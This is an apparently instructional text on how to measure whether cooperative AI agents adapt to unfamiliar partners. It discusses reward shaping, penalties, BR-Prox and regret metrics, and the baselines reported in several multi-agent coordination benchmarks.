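If Alice knew Bob's type, she could average 2 points per round with either type. But she has to make her first move without knowing it, and that move is wrong for one of the types. After one round she can tell which type Bob is, but by then it may be too late to reach that average.

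Suppose she plays 1 in the first round with probability p. Her long-run average is at most 1 + p with the first type and 2 − p with the second. These bounds add up to 3, so she can't guarantee more than 1.5. She gets 1.5 by tossing a coin at the start and sticking to the result.

If the two types are equally likely, an Alice who always plays 1 also averages 1.5. The best fixed score and the best inferring score are both 1.5, and the informed ceiling is 2. The value of adaptation is therefore zero, even though the types call for different responses and one round is enough to tell them apart. If Alice could see Bob's first choice before making her own, she would average 2 with both types, and adaptation would be worth 0.5 points per round.

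Few real partners hold a grudge forever, but Loftin and Oliehoek point out that someone might well fall back on a safe option when a new partner doesn't behave as expected. They also prove a stronger result about partners who do forgive. With such a partner, Alice can commit to any fixed action at any time and get the same long-run average as if she had played it from the start.

The proof uses a matching game with N options, where a match earns 1 point. With three options, this is the basic three-route task, except that it never ends and the partner may react to the agent. Whatever learning method the agent uses, there is a forgiving partner with whom it does worse than the best fixed action.

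Some agents eventually settle on one route. The partner in the proof chooses at random until such an agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner matches the agent every time the agent takes the route it was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. An agent that has settled on a different route matches a third of the time and observes nothing to suggest that it should switch, though it could match every time on the least likely route.

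Other agents never stop exploring. The partner predicts how long such an agent will stay on its current route, chooses at random until that time has passed, and only then joins that route. The agent has nearly always left by then. By staying on any one route, it could have matched the partner in every later round, but it never stays long enough to learn this.

For agents that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two cases. With N options, the shortfall per round can be made at least ½((N − 2)/N)², minus an arbitrarily small amount. This bound is about 0.06 points with three options and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

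The partner in the proof has to know the agent's learning method, and in some cases no computer program could carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner that is itself a program. So the theorem doesn't show that ordinary partners are impossible to learn to cooperate with.

Ordinary learners can still be very slow to respond. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play, which means he always plays the best response to how often Alice has chosen each action so far. If Alice has played 1 for 100 rounds, she has to play 2 for more than 100 rounds before he follows. If only 50 rounds remain, the switch will seem like a mistake, even though Bob would have followed given more time.

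Learning methods with guarantees exist for partners that always respond within a fixed time, whatever happened earlier. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest another restrictive assumption, that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given what it believes about the agent. ConventionPlay makes a similar assumption, since its training partners either keep to one convention or have learned to follow agents that do.

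A designer therefore can't test whether an agent adapts to every possible partner, and has to state which partners the test covers. The stubborn partners in the three-route task avoid the problem of irreversible early moves, because nothing the agent does changes their route. If partners can react, the designer should check whether any opening move is safe with all of them. If none is, the designer should either let the agent watch before it acts or expect even an ideal agent to fall short of the informed ceiling.

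The designer can then write a simple agent that explores by a fixed procedure, such as trying each route in turn and keeping the one that works, and run it with every partner type. If the agent finds the right response early enough in the episode to use it, the hidden preference is discoverable. If it doesn't, the designer should lengthen the episode or improve the feedback before testing anything else.

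## Sparse reward and credit for the joint result

An agent that can discover its partner's preference still needs a reason to act on it. A *sparse reward* is given only for the finished joint result, such as a delivered soup. A *shaped reward* is also given for steps along the way, such as putting an onion in a pot. Designers who use both in training usually add them together, with a weight for each kind of step. The reward of a partner with hidden preferences has the same form, but its weights describe what the partner likes, while the training weights are only meant to help the agent learn.

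### Points for steps

Rewards for intermediate steps can give a pair a good score for unfinished work. In the Overcooked game of *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that process images and text, two cooks have 50 time steps. They earn 2 points for each onion they put in a pot, 2 for picking up a dish at the right time, 2 for plating the soup and 10 for delivering it. With three onions per soup, one delivered soup earns 20 points, the same as two soups that the cooks plate but never deliver. A cook who can reach everything could also earn all the step points alone.

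Step rewards also teach the agent one way of working before it has met any partner. If picking up plates earns more reward than fetching onions, the agent may learn to take the plates by habit. It will then do well with a partner who prefers to fetch onions, but get in the way of one who prefers to pick up plates.

For these reasons, a designer who uses step rewards in training should still score the tested agent only on finished results. This scoring still isn't enough if a partner can finish the task alone.

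### What a sparse reward costs

An untrained agent rarely finishes a long job by chance, so a sparse reward gives it very little to learn from at first. A stricter three-route task might give one point only if the players match in all of the last four rounds. An agent that copies its partner would always earn the point, while one that chooses at random would earn it in one episode out of 81. If every match in those rounds were rewarded, the random agent would earn something in 80 per cent of episodes.

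In a thousand episodes, the random agent succeeds about 12 times, and these few successes strongly influence what it learns next. If the three partner types are equally common, 12 successes will split evenly among the routes only about 7 per cent of the time, so one route will usually look better than another by luck.

Each success also has two possible explanations. If both players took the second route four times in a row, the agent could learn either to copy its partner or always to take the second route. Only copying works with all three types of partner, but the reward for that episode is the same either way.

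A shared reward doesn't show whose actions earned it, either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the credit assignment problem. An agent may add the right ingredient and still get no reward because its partner ruins the soup, and the agent can't tell from the reward alone whether the mistake was its own.

Agents can become too cautious as a result. Suppose a joint plan earns 10 points if both players follow it and nothing otherwise, while a safe plan earns 4 whatever the partner does. If the partner is still learning and joins in 30 per cent of the time, the joint plan averages only 3 points. The agent gives it up, the partner does the same, and neither discovers that it can earn 10.

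Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several learning rules that counter it by giving less weight to bad results. These rules help when both players are still learning, but an agent that uses them with a stubborn partner may take longer to notice that the partner will never join in.

### Shaping that fades or cancels out

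A common remedy is to multiply the step rewards by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 during training, so that the agent gets help early on and is eventually rewarded only for finished jobs. But the agent may keep the habits it learned from the step rewards after they are gone. An agent that has learned to handle the plates earns 20 points per soup and would earn the same by fetching the onions, so it has no reason to change unless it trains with partners who need it to.

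Designers also have to make sure that an agent can't collect step rewards by repeating actions that undo each other. The events that *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* lists for shaping include putting an onion on a counter and picking one up again. If both were rewarded, an agent could keep collecting rewards by putting down and picking up the same onion.

*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. The designer chooses a function Φ that measures how far the job has progressed, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the state changes from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the added rewards over an episode sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because the terms in between cancel. Moving an onion back and forth therefore adds nothing to the total. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at the end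 of every episode, the total is the same whatever the agent does, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best. It may still influence which of several equally good policies the agent finds first.

In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues reward a step only if it fits the current recipe. Without this condition, the cooks could earn points by filling the pot with the wrong ingredients.

### Penalties for wrong results

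Guessing can be a good strategy if wrong results carry no penalty. In some OvercookedV2 layouts, one cook can reach everything needed to make a soup but can't see which of two recipes is wanted. That cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups. At 20 points for each correct soup, this would average 10 points per delivery. Gessler and colleagues therefore subtract 20 points for a wrong soup, which brings the average down to zero.

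If n recipes are equally likely and the right one earns a reward of W, a penalty of W/(n − 1) for a wrong guess makes the expected reward of guessing at random zero. With three recipes, as with the three colours in ColorGrid, the penalty is half the reward.

A penalty changes which strategy is best only if the agent can choose how often to try. In the sparse three-route task, the agent has to pick a route in the last round. If a match scores 1 point and a mismatch loses half a point, the average score is 1.5 times the match rate, minus 0.5. The penalty lowers the guesser's average score from 0.33 to 0, but it can't change how any two agents rank.

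When agents can choose not to deliver, a penalty for wrong deliveries can make doing nothing look good. In OvercookedV2's simpler protocol layout, self-play agents averaged −81 points with strangers, which amounts to about four more wrong soups than right ones per episode. Two cooks who stood still would have scored zero, as would a pair that delivered five right soups and five wrong ones. A designer should therefore report the numbers of right and wrong soups separately.

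Penalties can also make a task harder to learn. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) used a game in which a fixed number of agents had to choose a certain action. When the researchers added a penalty for agents with similar private signals both choosing it, all the standard learning methods succeeded much less often, but a method that modelled how the agents' actions depend on one another still did well.

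### Same goal, different step rewards

Partners can have the same goal even though they were trained with different step rewards. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, give the example of self-driving cars from different companies. Each car's goal is to reach a destination, but the companies may weigh speed and safety differently in training.

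Powell and colleagues tested this in three Overcooked kitchens:

1. They chose ten sets of weights for six features: putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up a soup, and being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. Each weight was between 0 and 10.
2. For each set, they trained a varied population of agents and one more agent that learned to work with all of them.
3. They combined the ten extra agents into a single player, which took whichever action got the most votes.
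4. They tested this player with partners trained separately, using randomly chosen weights that the player didn't know.

They compared four ways to choose the weights. One was purely random, and another spread each weight evenly over its range. The third used a small neural network, trained on 41 earlier results, to predict which weights would earn the highest sparse reward. For the fourth, they gave the same results to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for varied sets of weights that would perform well.

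The table gives the average sparse reward with unfamiliar partners. The cooks share one space in Random3, while the other two kitchens encourage or force them to cooperate.

| Training of the tested player | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten agents voting, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Voting, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
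| Voting, weights from the language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Voting, weights from the neural network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Voting, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

The two best methods scored 62 to 119 per cent more than ten voting agents with standard weights. But voting without any variety in the step rewards had already more than tripled the score in Random3 and raised it by 59 per cent in Unident_S.

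Variety may not explain all of the remaining improvement either. The reward weights selected by the neural network covered only 63 per cent of the possible range, compared with 97 per cent for the evenly spread weights, yet both methods did about equally well. The network tended to select high rewards for handling ingredients, dishes and soups, so its agents may have learned to cook better. Powell and colleagues could test this by training ten agents with the single best set of weights and letting them vote.

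Powell and colleagues define the player as having no memory of its partner's earlier actions. The results are therefore evidence that the player copes with a wider range of partners, not that it learns their habits.

They also show that including step rewards in the final score can be misleading. In Random0_Medium, the player with the language model's weights had the highest shaped reward of all, 146, but the lowest sparse reward of the four methods with varied weights.

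### Separate accounts for solo and joint work

A total score can stay almost the same while coordination changes. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) studied agents that choose jobs from a shared list. If several choose the same job, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. When the researchers penalised these clashes in training, the agents coordinated differently, but their reward for the jobs themselves hardly changed.

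*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a benchmark that scores joint work separately. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore a newly generated world for up to 10,000 steps, gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Ordinary achievements, such as collecting iron, earn *base reward* (up to 217 points), and joint achievements earn *coordination reward* (up to 159 points). Each achievement counts once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it, so one capable agent could earn much of the base reward.

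The joint tasks have different rules:

- **Hard synchronous tasks** need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, and an agent acting alone always fails.
- **Soft synchronous tasks** can work alone but pay a bonus if the agents act together.
- **Handovers** need one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a time limit.

A single setting controls how hard coordination is. From Easy to Hard, the time limit for a handover falls from 17 steps to 6, and the chance that a solo attempt at a soft task fails rises from 30 to 90 per cent. Agents also become much worse at jobs that belong to another role. The number of opportunities for joint work stays the same.

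Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models in teams of three copies. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, wrote a scripted policy that could see the whole world, and played one session themselves at each of two difficulty levels. The table gives selected results at the Hard level, as percentages of the maximum reward.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
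| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted policy | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 came second among the language models in total reward but tied for tenth in coordination. It earned about 26 base points and 7 coordination points, while Gemma 4 31B earned about 16 and 14. Their totals, 32 and 30, are too close to tell the models apart, and they don't show that Gemma earned twice as much from joint work.

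The difficulty setting also affected the agents trained for 100 million steps more than their total score shows. Their coordination score fell from 20.0 per cent on Easy to 5.6 on Hard, while their base score rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. The language models had an average total score of about 6 per cent at every difficulty, probably because most of them coordinated too poorly for the setting to matter.

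Even agents trained for a billion steps earned nothing from construction, where a team has to gather materials, meet at a site and build together. Gemini earned 7 per cent of the available construction reward without any training in the game. Tessera and colleagues suggest that such a long sequence of actions is hard to discover by trial and error, and that the strongest language models benefit from prior knowledge.

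When the researchers stopped Gemini's agents from sending messages, their coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while their base score fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. The coordination score therefore seems to measure coordination. In six teams that mixed different models, the coordination score averaged 3.3 percentage points lower than when the same models played with copies of themselves. The base score was 1.1 points higher, so the total was only 0.8 points lower.

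Alem's agents can talk, and by default they know the rules for joint work and see what each nearby target requires, so Alem doesn't test whether an agent can discover a partner's hidden preference. Without these rules and cues, Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 0.7, while its base score rose from 7.3 to 10.1. A designer can use the same two scores to test adaptation, but has to add partners who differ.

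The November 2026 version of the Alem paper has no results for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, or for any Claude model. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on household tasks in *CoCoBench*, and scored success and coordination separately. GPT-5.6-sol completed 85 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 78 per cent, with coordination scores of 0.90 and 0.87 out of 1. But in these tests one model planned for the whole team, so the agents didn't have to work out what the others would do.

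Teams can still succeed often while coordinating poorly in this easier setting. On tasks that the agents could divide among themselves, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 89 per cent of the time but had a coordination score of only 0.48. For these tasks, the score is the time a well-divided plan would take, divided by the time the team took, so Haiku's teams took roughly twice as long as they needed to.

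## Comparing a score with what each partner made possible

A score depends on the partner's ability as well as the agent's. For each of its test partners, *CooT* lists the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, most of these scores are 200 or 220 points, but one is 80. An agent that scores 80 may have done as well as possible with that one partner, or missed nearly two thirds of the available points with another.

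The gap between self-play and cross-play can be small because an agent does badly with everyone, or because separately trained agents happen to share a habit. The gap also depends on how the unfamiliar partners were trained. In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Hanabi agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a leading method for zero-shot coordination. These agents did well with others trained by the same method, but poorly with agents trained by ordinary self-play. A small gap among agents trained by one method is therefore weak evidence of how well they will play with agents trained by another.

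### One set of scores, two rankings

*BR-Prox*, short for best-response proximity, compares the agent with the best response to the same partner. Wang and colleagues introduced it with ZSC-Eval. For tested agent π and partner i, it is

J(π, πᵢ) / J(BRᵢ, πᵢ)

where BRᵢ is an approximate best response to partner i. The ratios are then averaged over the partners.

*Cooperative regret* is instead a difference, J(BRᵢ, πᵢ) − J(π, πᵢ), which is the number of points the agent failed to earn with that partner. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) train agents to reduce the largest such loss, called the *worst-case cooperative regret*.

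Suppose agents A and B each play with two partners from Asymmetric Advantages, whose best responses score 220 and 80.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the strong partner (220 possible) | 176 | 110 |
| Score with the weak partner (80 possible) | 16 | 64 |
| Average score | **96** | 87 |
| Average BR-Prox | 0.50 | **0.65** |
| Average regret (lower is better) | **54** | 63 |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | **64** | 110 |
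| Lowest score | 16 | **64** |

A has the higher average score because it does well with the partner that offers more points. B has the higher BR-Prox because the ratio weights both partners equally, and B earns 50 and 80 per cent of the possible points with them, while A earns 80 and 20.

Average regret always ranks agents in the same order as average score. As the ROTATE paper points out, the best response's score doesn't depend on the tested agent, so subtracting the agent's score from it can't change the order.

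The average score is the right measure if every lost soup matters equally, but BR-Prox is better for judging how well an agent fits in with different partners. Neither ranking shows which of A and B adapts, because both could be following fixed plans that happen to suit one partner more than the other.

### Where BR-Prox misleads

BR-Prox is only as accurate as its estimate of the best response. If the best possible score is 220 but training finds a response worth 160, an agent that scores 160 gets a perfect ratio. In the ROTATE experiments, the researchers raised the estimate whenever any agent beat it. This helps, but the estimate is still too low if no agent has found the best response.

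The ratio is also unstable when the best response scores very little. If the best response delivers one soup, a single delivery moves the ratio from 0 to 1. If it delivers none, the ratio is undefined, and *CooT* excludes those partners.

Even an ideal agent may be unable to reach a ratio of 1. In the three-route task with equally common types, the best agent that infers its partner's type has to guess in the first round, so it averages 4.33 points out of 5, which gives a BR-Prox of 0.87.

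How experimenters combine the ratios also matters. Wang and colleagues' ZSC-Eval uses the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of outliers, but those may be the partners that reveal a lack of adaptation. Suppose that in the three-route task, eight of ten partners take the first route, one takes the second, and one takes the third. An agent that always takes the first route has a ratio of 1 with eight partners and 0 with two. The interquartile mean drops both zeros, so the agent gets a perfect BR-Prox of 1.0 without adapting.

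Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the ratios, but here both ends of that range are 1. A table with one row per partner type would show the problem at once.

### Worst cases

Worst-case regret identifies the agent that always takes the first route, because that agent loses all 5 points with a partner on another route, however rare such partners are. An agent that opens with a random route and then copies its partner loses an average of 0.67 points with each type of partner. If it always opens with the first route instead, its worst-case regret is 1.

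Some regret may be unavoidable. In an example from the ROTATE paper, two players each pick up one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which partner it has can't have zero regret with both. The best it can do is toss a coin, which fails half the time with each.

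Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare worst-case regret with *worst-case utility*, the agent's lowest score with any partner. They prefer worst-case utility when a score below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. The lowest score often reflects the weakest partner. If no agent can score above zero with one of the partners, every agent's lowest score is at most zero, but an agent that scores zero with that partner has no regret there.

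Both measures can depend on a single badly built partner. The ROTATE paper describes a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The best response to this robot is to keep a distance, which scores well, so the robot seems competent. An agent that steps too close even once can do nothing more in that episode, so its regret is large.

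A designer who searches for partners with high regret may create many like this. In a five-round matching game, either player could end the game for a 1-point penalty. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game almost always ended it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. When the training objective also required partners to be possible to work with from the situations that arose during play, this behaviour nearly disappeared. A designer can check for the problem by letting the best response take over from the tested agent partway through an episode. If it can't score either, the partner may have made recovery impossible.

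### Regret over many episodes

Nekoei and colleagues measure how quickly an agent improves with a new partner. Their *adaptation regret* over T episodes is

R = T × C − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)

where cₜ is the score in episode t and C is an upper bound on the score with that partner. C can be the highest score in the game, the best response's score or the partner's self-play score. For two agents with the same partner, C adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which has less regret.

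The length of the test can change which agent has the lower regret. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, suppose one agent scores 20 in every episode and never improves, while another scores 5 for 40 episodes and 25 from then on. After 100 episodes, the first has a regret of 500 and the second 800, so a test of that length would favour the agent that never improves. After 200 episodes, the totals are 1,000 and 800.

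Nekoei and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared Off-Belief Learning with independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent treats the other players as part of the environment. With a varied set of partners, agents trained by the two methods began with about the same score. The Q-learning agents were ahead after 20,000 episodes, but the Off-Belief Learning agents later overtook them. The researchers therefore plot the scores at several points as well as the regret.

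These agents also kept updating their networks while playing with each new partner, and most needed millions of episodes to adapt well. This is much slower than adapting within an episode, and no human partner would play that many episodes.

### Kitchens that do and don't separate methods

Wang and colleagues used BR-Prox to compare seven training methods for ZSC-Eval. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods were hard to tell apart, and even plain self-play did well. The cooks share few resources in these kitchens, so they have few ways to obstruct each other.

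The ROTATE experiments suggest that Asymmetric Advantages requires little cooperation. The best agent there had trained with partners whose objective was to minimise its score. The same training method performed worst in Forced Coordination, where a cook can't make and serve soup alone.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences between methods when they used kitchens where cooks had to pass ingredients both ways or share a corridor, and when they added more recipes. Training with a larger pool of partners clearly helped only in the kitchens with several recipes. Wang and colleagues advise designers to make the task more complex.

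A kitchen can give methods different scores without testing whether they adapt. *CooT* reports BR-Prox scores from 0.15 to 0.96 for Bothway Coordination, one of the kitchens where ingredients move both ways. An agent that imitates best responses but has no memory gets 0.94, so the differences there evidently have little to do with remembering what a partner is like.

Wang and colleagues also split their test partners at the median self-play score and found that agents had a lower BR-Prox with the more expert half. They suggest that training pools contain too few different experts. Another possible reason is that the best response to a weak partner is often to do most of the work, which any good cook can do, while a skilled partner has firmer habits that the agent must fit in with. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could test whether an agent that works alone also does relatively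 better with weak partners.

In a football game with three attackers, BR-Prox distinguished self-play, which scored 0.20, from the other six methods. Five of those six scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with confidence intervals that overlapped almost completely.

### A random agent that does as well as the trained ones

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) shows why a report needs simple baselines. It introduces ICRL4AHT, a test for agents that are meant to learn from the history of play. The network of such an agent stays fixed, but its input includes earlier episodes, so it could in principle improve with each new episode with the same partner.

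The researchers trained 80 partners by reinforcement learning and recorded new agents as they learned to play with them. They used the recordings to train two kinds of agent:

- **Algorithm Distillation** predicts the next action in recordings that run from clumsy play to skilled play. If it picks up the pattern of improvement, it should also improve with a new partner.
- **Decision-Pretrained Transformer** predicts what a skilled agent would do, given examples of earlier play with the partner.

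The test partners were scripts from four families, with five versions per family. Each version played 100 episodes. The least helpful family follows the recipe but gets little done alone. The next keeps to its own part of the kitchen, the third specialises in one stage of the work, and the most self-sufficient picks whichever job seems most useful.

The table gives average scores for Algorithm Distillation, Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that acts at random, in that order.

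| Layout | Least helpful family | Most self-sufficient family |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 0.0 / 0.0 / −4.6 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 35.2 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 0.0 / 0.0 / −1.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 38.8 |
| Test-Time Simple | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Test-Time Wide | −18.0 / −23.4 / 0.0 | −6.3 / −9.3 / 0.0 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 38.9 |
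| Demo Cook Wide | −3.2 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 11.5 / 0.8 |

With the most self-sufficient family of partners, the random agent scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six layouts. The partner was evidently making two soups by itself, so the trained agents' seemingly perfect score of 40 shows only that they didn't get in the way.

In Grounded Coordination Simple, the trained agents beat the random one by only about 5 points with all four families. An agent loses 5 points each time it presses the recipe button, so one accidental press per episode by the random agent would explain the whole difference, and an agent that stood still might have matched the trained ones.

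Averaged over all layouts and families, Algorithm Distillation scored 8.1, while Decision-Pretrained Transformer and the random agent both scored 7.4. (The paper's text gives different averages, which don't match its tables.) The trained agents clearly beat the random one in Demo Cook Wide but lost this advantage in Test-Time Wide.

### When a flat curve is evidence

The trained agents' scores hardly changed over the 100 episodes, and their average score in the last 20 was little higher than in the first 20. The researchers conclude that the agents failed to work out what their partners were doing.

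That conclusion needs a best-response score, and the paper gives none for the scripted families. It reports only how well agents learned to play with the training partners. In four layouts, both trained agents scored zero with the two least helpful families. Those partners may have needed a kind of help the agents never learned to give, or scoring with them may have been impossible. The family that keeps to its own area includes versions that block passages, hoard ingredients or barely move. The researchers could find out which explanation is right by training an agent with each script, as they had already done with the 80 training partners.

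A flat curve at 40 is equally hard to interpret, since 40 might be the most that anyone could earn with that partner.

The results in Test-Time Wide are much better evidence of failure. A wrong soup loses 20 points, so a score of −18 means about one more wrong soup than right ones per episode. The random agent scored zero, so the trained agents could have done better, even if only by helping less. They failed to discover this in 100 episodes with the same partner.

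Several changes failed to fix the problem. When Algorithm Distillation was also given its partner's previous action, its score with the least helpful family in Test-Time Wide rose from −18.0 to −2.2, but the score still didn't improve from one episode to the next. Larger networks and longer histories (up to 10,000 steps) made little difference.

### A method that did improve with its partners

The earlier *CooT* reports success with a design based on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Its agent learned from recordings of 36 best responses, each playing with its own partner. In testing, the agent played 50 consecutive episodes with each unfamiliar partner, using the five most recent episodes as input.

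The table compares its BR-Prox with that of a memoryless agent that imitates the same kind of recordings, and with that of Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains one policy with many partners.

| Layout | Imitation without memory | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
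| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

CooT leads most clearly in the ring with several recipes, where there is more to learn about a partner. In the ordinary ring and in Asymmetric Advantages, it does no better than a single policy trained with many partners.

CooT's scores rose over roughly the first 15 episodes. This is better evidence of adaptation than a high average, because the network didn't change. But an agent might also play better with any partner once its history is no longer empty. The researchers therefore switched partners partway through a test in Coordination Ring. CooT took between one and six episodes to reach the score it normally got with the new partner. Its history holds five episodes, so it recovered at about the time the old partner's episodes had dropped out of that history.

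Several differences could explain why CooT improved and the ICRL4AHT agents didn't. CooT's test partners came from much the same process as its training partners, whereas ICRL4AHT switched from trained partners to scripted ones for testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ICRL4AHT agents still improved very little with unfamiliar trained partners. Their cooks also saw only a small area around themselves, and their recordings covered only the first 100 steps of each 400-step episode.

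Thirty-six people also played with four of the agents in Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5 points with them. Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged 40.5, the lowest of the four, although it had been slightly ahead with simulated partners. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. These games have no BR-Prox score because no one can train a best response to a person who is also adapting.

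### One generalist or several specialists

To avoid producing a static generalist, Ni and colleagues group the training partners by how well they play with one another and train a specialist for each group. During play, one set of neural networks predicts what a partner from each group would do next, such as fetching an onion, and another network makes a prediction based on all the groups together. The agent uses the specialist whose group gives the closest match.

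The specialists did at least as well as a single policy in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, both methods improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the specialists improved more.

This supports the use of specialists, but a lower score doesn't prove that the single policy is static, because it might adapt slowly or badly. Comparing its score with the best fixed score would help to settle this. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, if all codes are equally common, a Bob who never adapts can't average more than zero, so a reliably positive score would show that Bob adapts.

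The same baseline is missing for the specialists. Performance fell when the researchers removed the step that chooses between them, which suggests that the choice matters. But an agent that chooses should have to beat the best single specialist, because choosing badly can be worse than always using the same one. In the three-route task with 80 per cent of partners on the first route, picking one of the three route specialists at random averages 1.67 points, while always using the first averages 4.0.

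Ni and colleagues also counted how often each agent took the same action as the agent trained with that partner. A rival method matched those actions more often but had a lower average score. Matching actions is a poor measure of performance when several actions are equally good.

### The three baselines a report needs

An experimenter should run three baselines with the same partners as the tested agent, and give the results for each partner type.

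A random agent's score with a partner shows roughly how much that partner earns without useful help. If the random agent scores nearly as much as the best response, scores with that partner can't show much about how well other agents adapt.

The best fixed score is the most an agent can score without learning about its partner. To estimate it, the experimenter can pair a range of candidates with every partner and take the highest average score. Candidates might include an agent that stands still, a good solo cook and the best response to each partner type. A best response that reacts to what its partner is like isn't fixed, so the experimenter may have to restrict it to one way of working.

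This baseline can be much harder to beat than a random agent. In the three-route task with the lopsided mix, where 80 per cent of partners take the first route, the baseline is 4.0 points, while a random agent averages 1.67.

The third baseline is the informed ceiling, which the experimenter estimates by averaging the best-response scores. Without it, a score of zero could mean that the agent failed or that success was impossible.

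With the best fixed score F and the informed ceiling C, we can express an agent's score S as a share of the distance between them:

(S − F) / (C − F)

In the three-route task, the best inferring agent gets (4.33 − 1.67) / (5 − 1.67) = 0.8 with equally common types and (4.8 − 4.0) / (5 − 4.0) = 0.8 with the lopsided mix. Its share in a game of n rounds is (n − 1)/n, because it must guess in one round. An agent that always takes the first route gets zero with both mixes, but its average BR-Prox rises from 0.33 with equally common types to 0.80 with the lopsided mix.

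The share becomes unstable when F and C are close, and it is undefined when they are equal. It can also be too high if the experimenter overlooks a good fixed plan. In a kitchen task, an agent may beat every candidate fixed plan just by walking more efficiently, so the candidates need as much training as the agent being tested.

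## Swapping partners, removing memory and reading internal states

An agent that beats every fixed plan the experimenter tried may have learned about its partner, or it may just be better at the task. To find out which, the experimenter can take one trained agent and change only the information it has about its partner, or its ability to use that information. If the agent relies on that information, its behavior should change in a way the experimenter can predict.

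### Changing the partner during an episode

Suppose that before the fourth round of the basic three-route task, the experimenter replaces the partner with one that takes a different route. All three routes are equally common before and after the change. The table gives the chance of a match in each round.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
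| Always takes the first route | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Copies the partner's first choice for the rest of the game | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Copies the partner's latest choice | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |

Without the swap, both copying agents average 4.33 points, so an ordinary test doesn't distinguish them. The agent that ignores its partner is the only one whose average doesn't drop in round 4. A drop followed by a recovery is therefore better evidence of adaptation than a steady score.

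An agent can also be slow to change because it has seen too much of the old partner. If it takes whichever route it has seen most often, it needs four choices from the new partner to outweigh three from the old one, and 101 to outweigh a hundred.

A swap is informative only if the new partner requires a different response. *CooT* tested switching in Coordination Ring with three partners that had hidden preferences. One lost reward for staying on the same tile, one gained reward for staying there, and one lost a lot of reward for picking up dishes. The table gives the number of episodes CooT took to reach its usual score with the new partner.

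| Pair of partners | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Active and still | 6 | 5 |
| Active and dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
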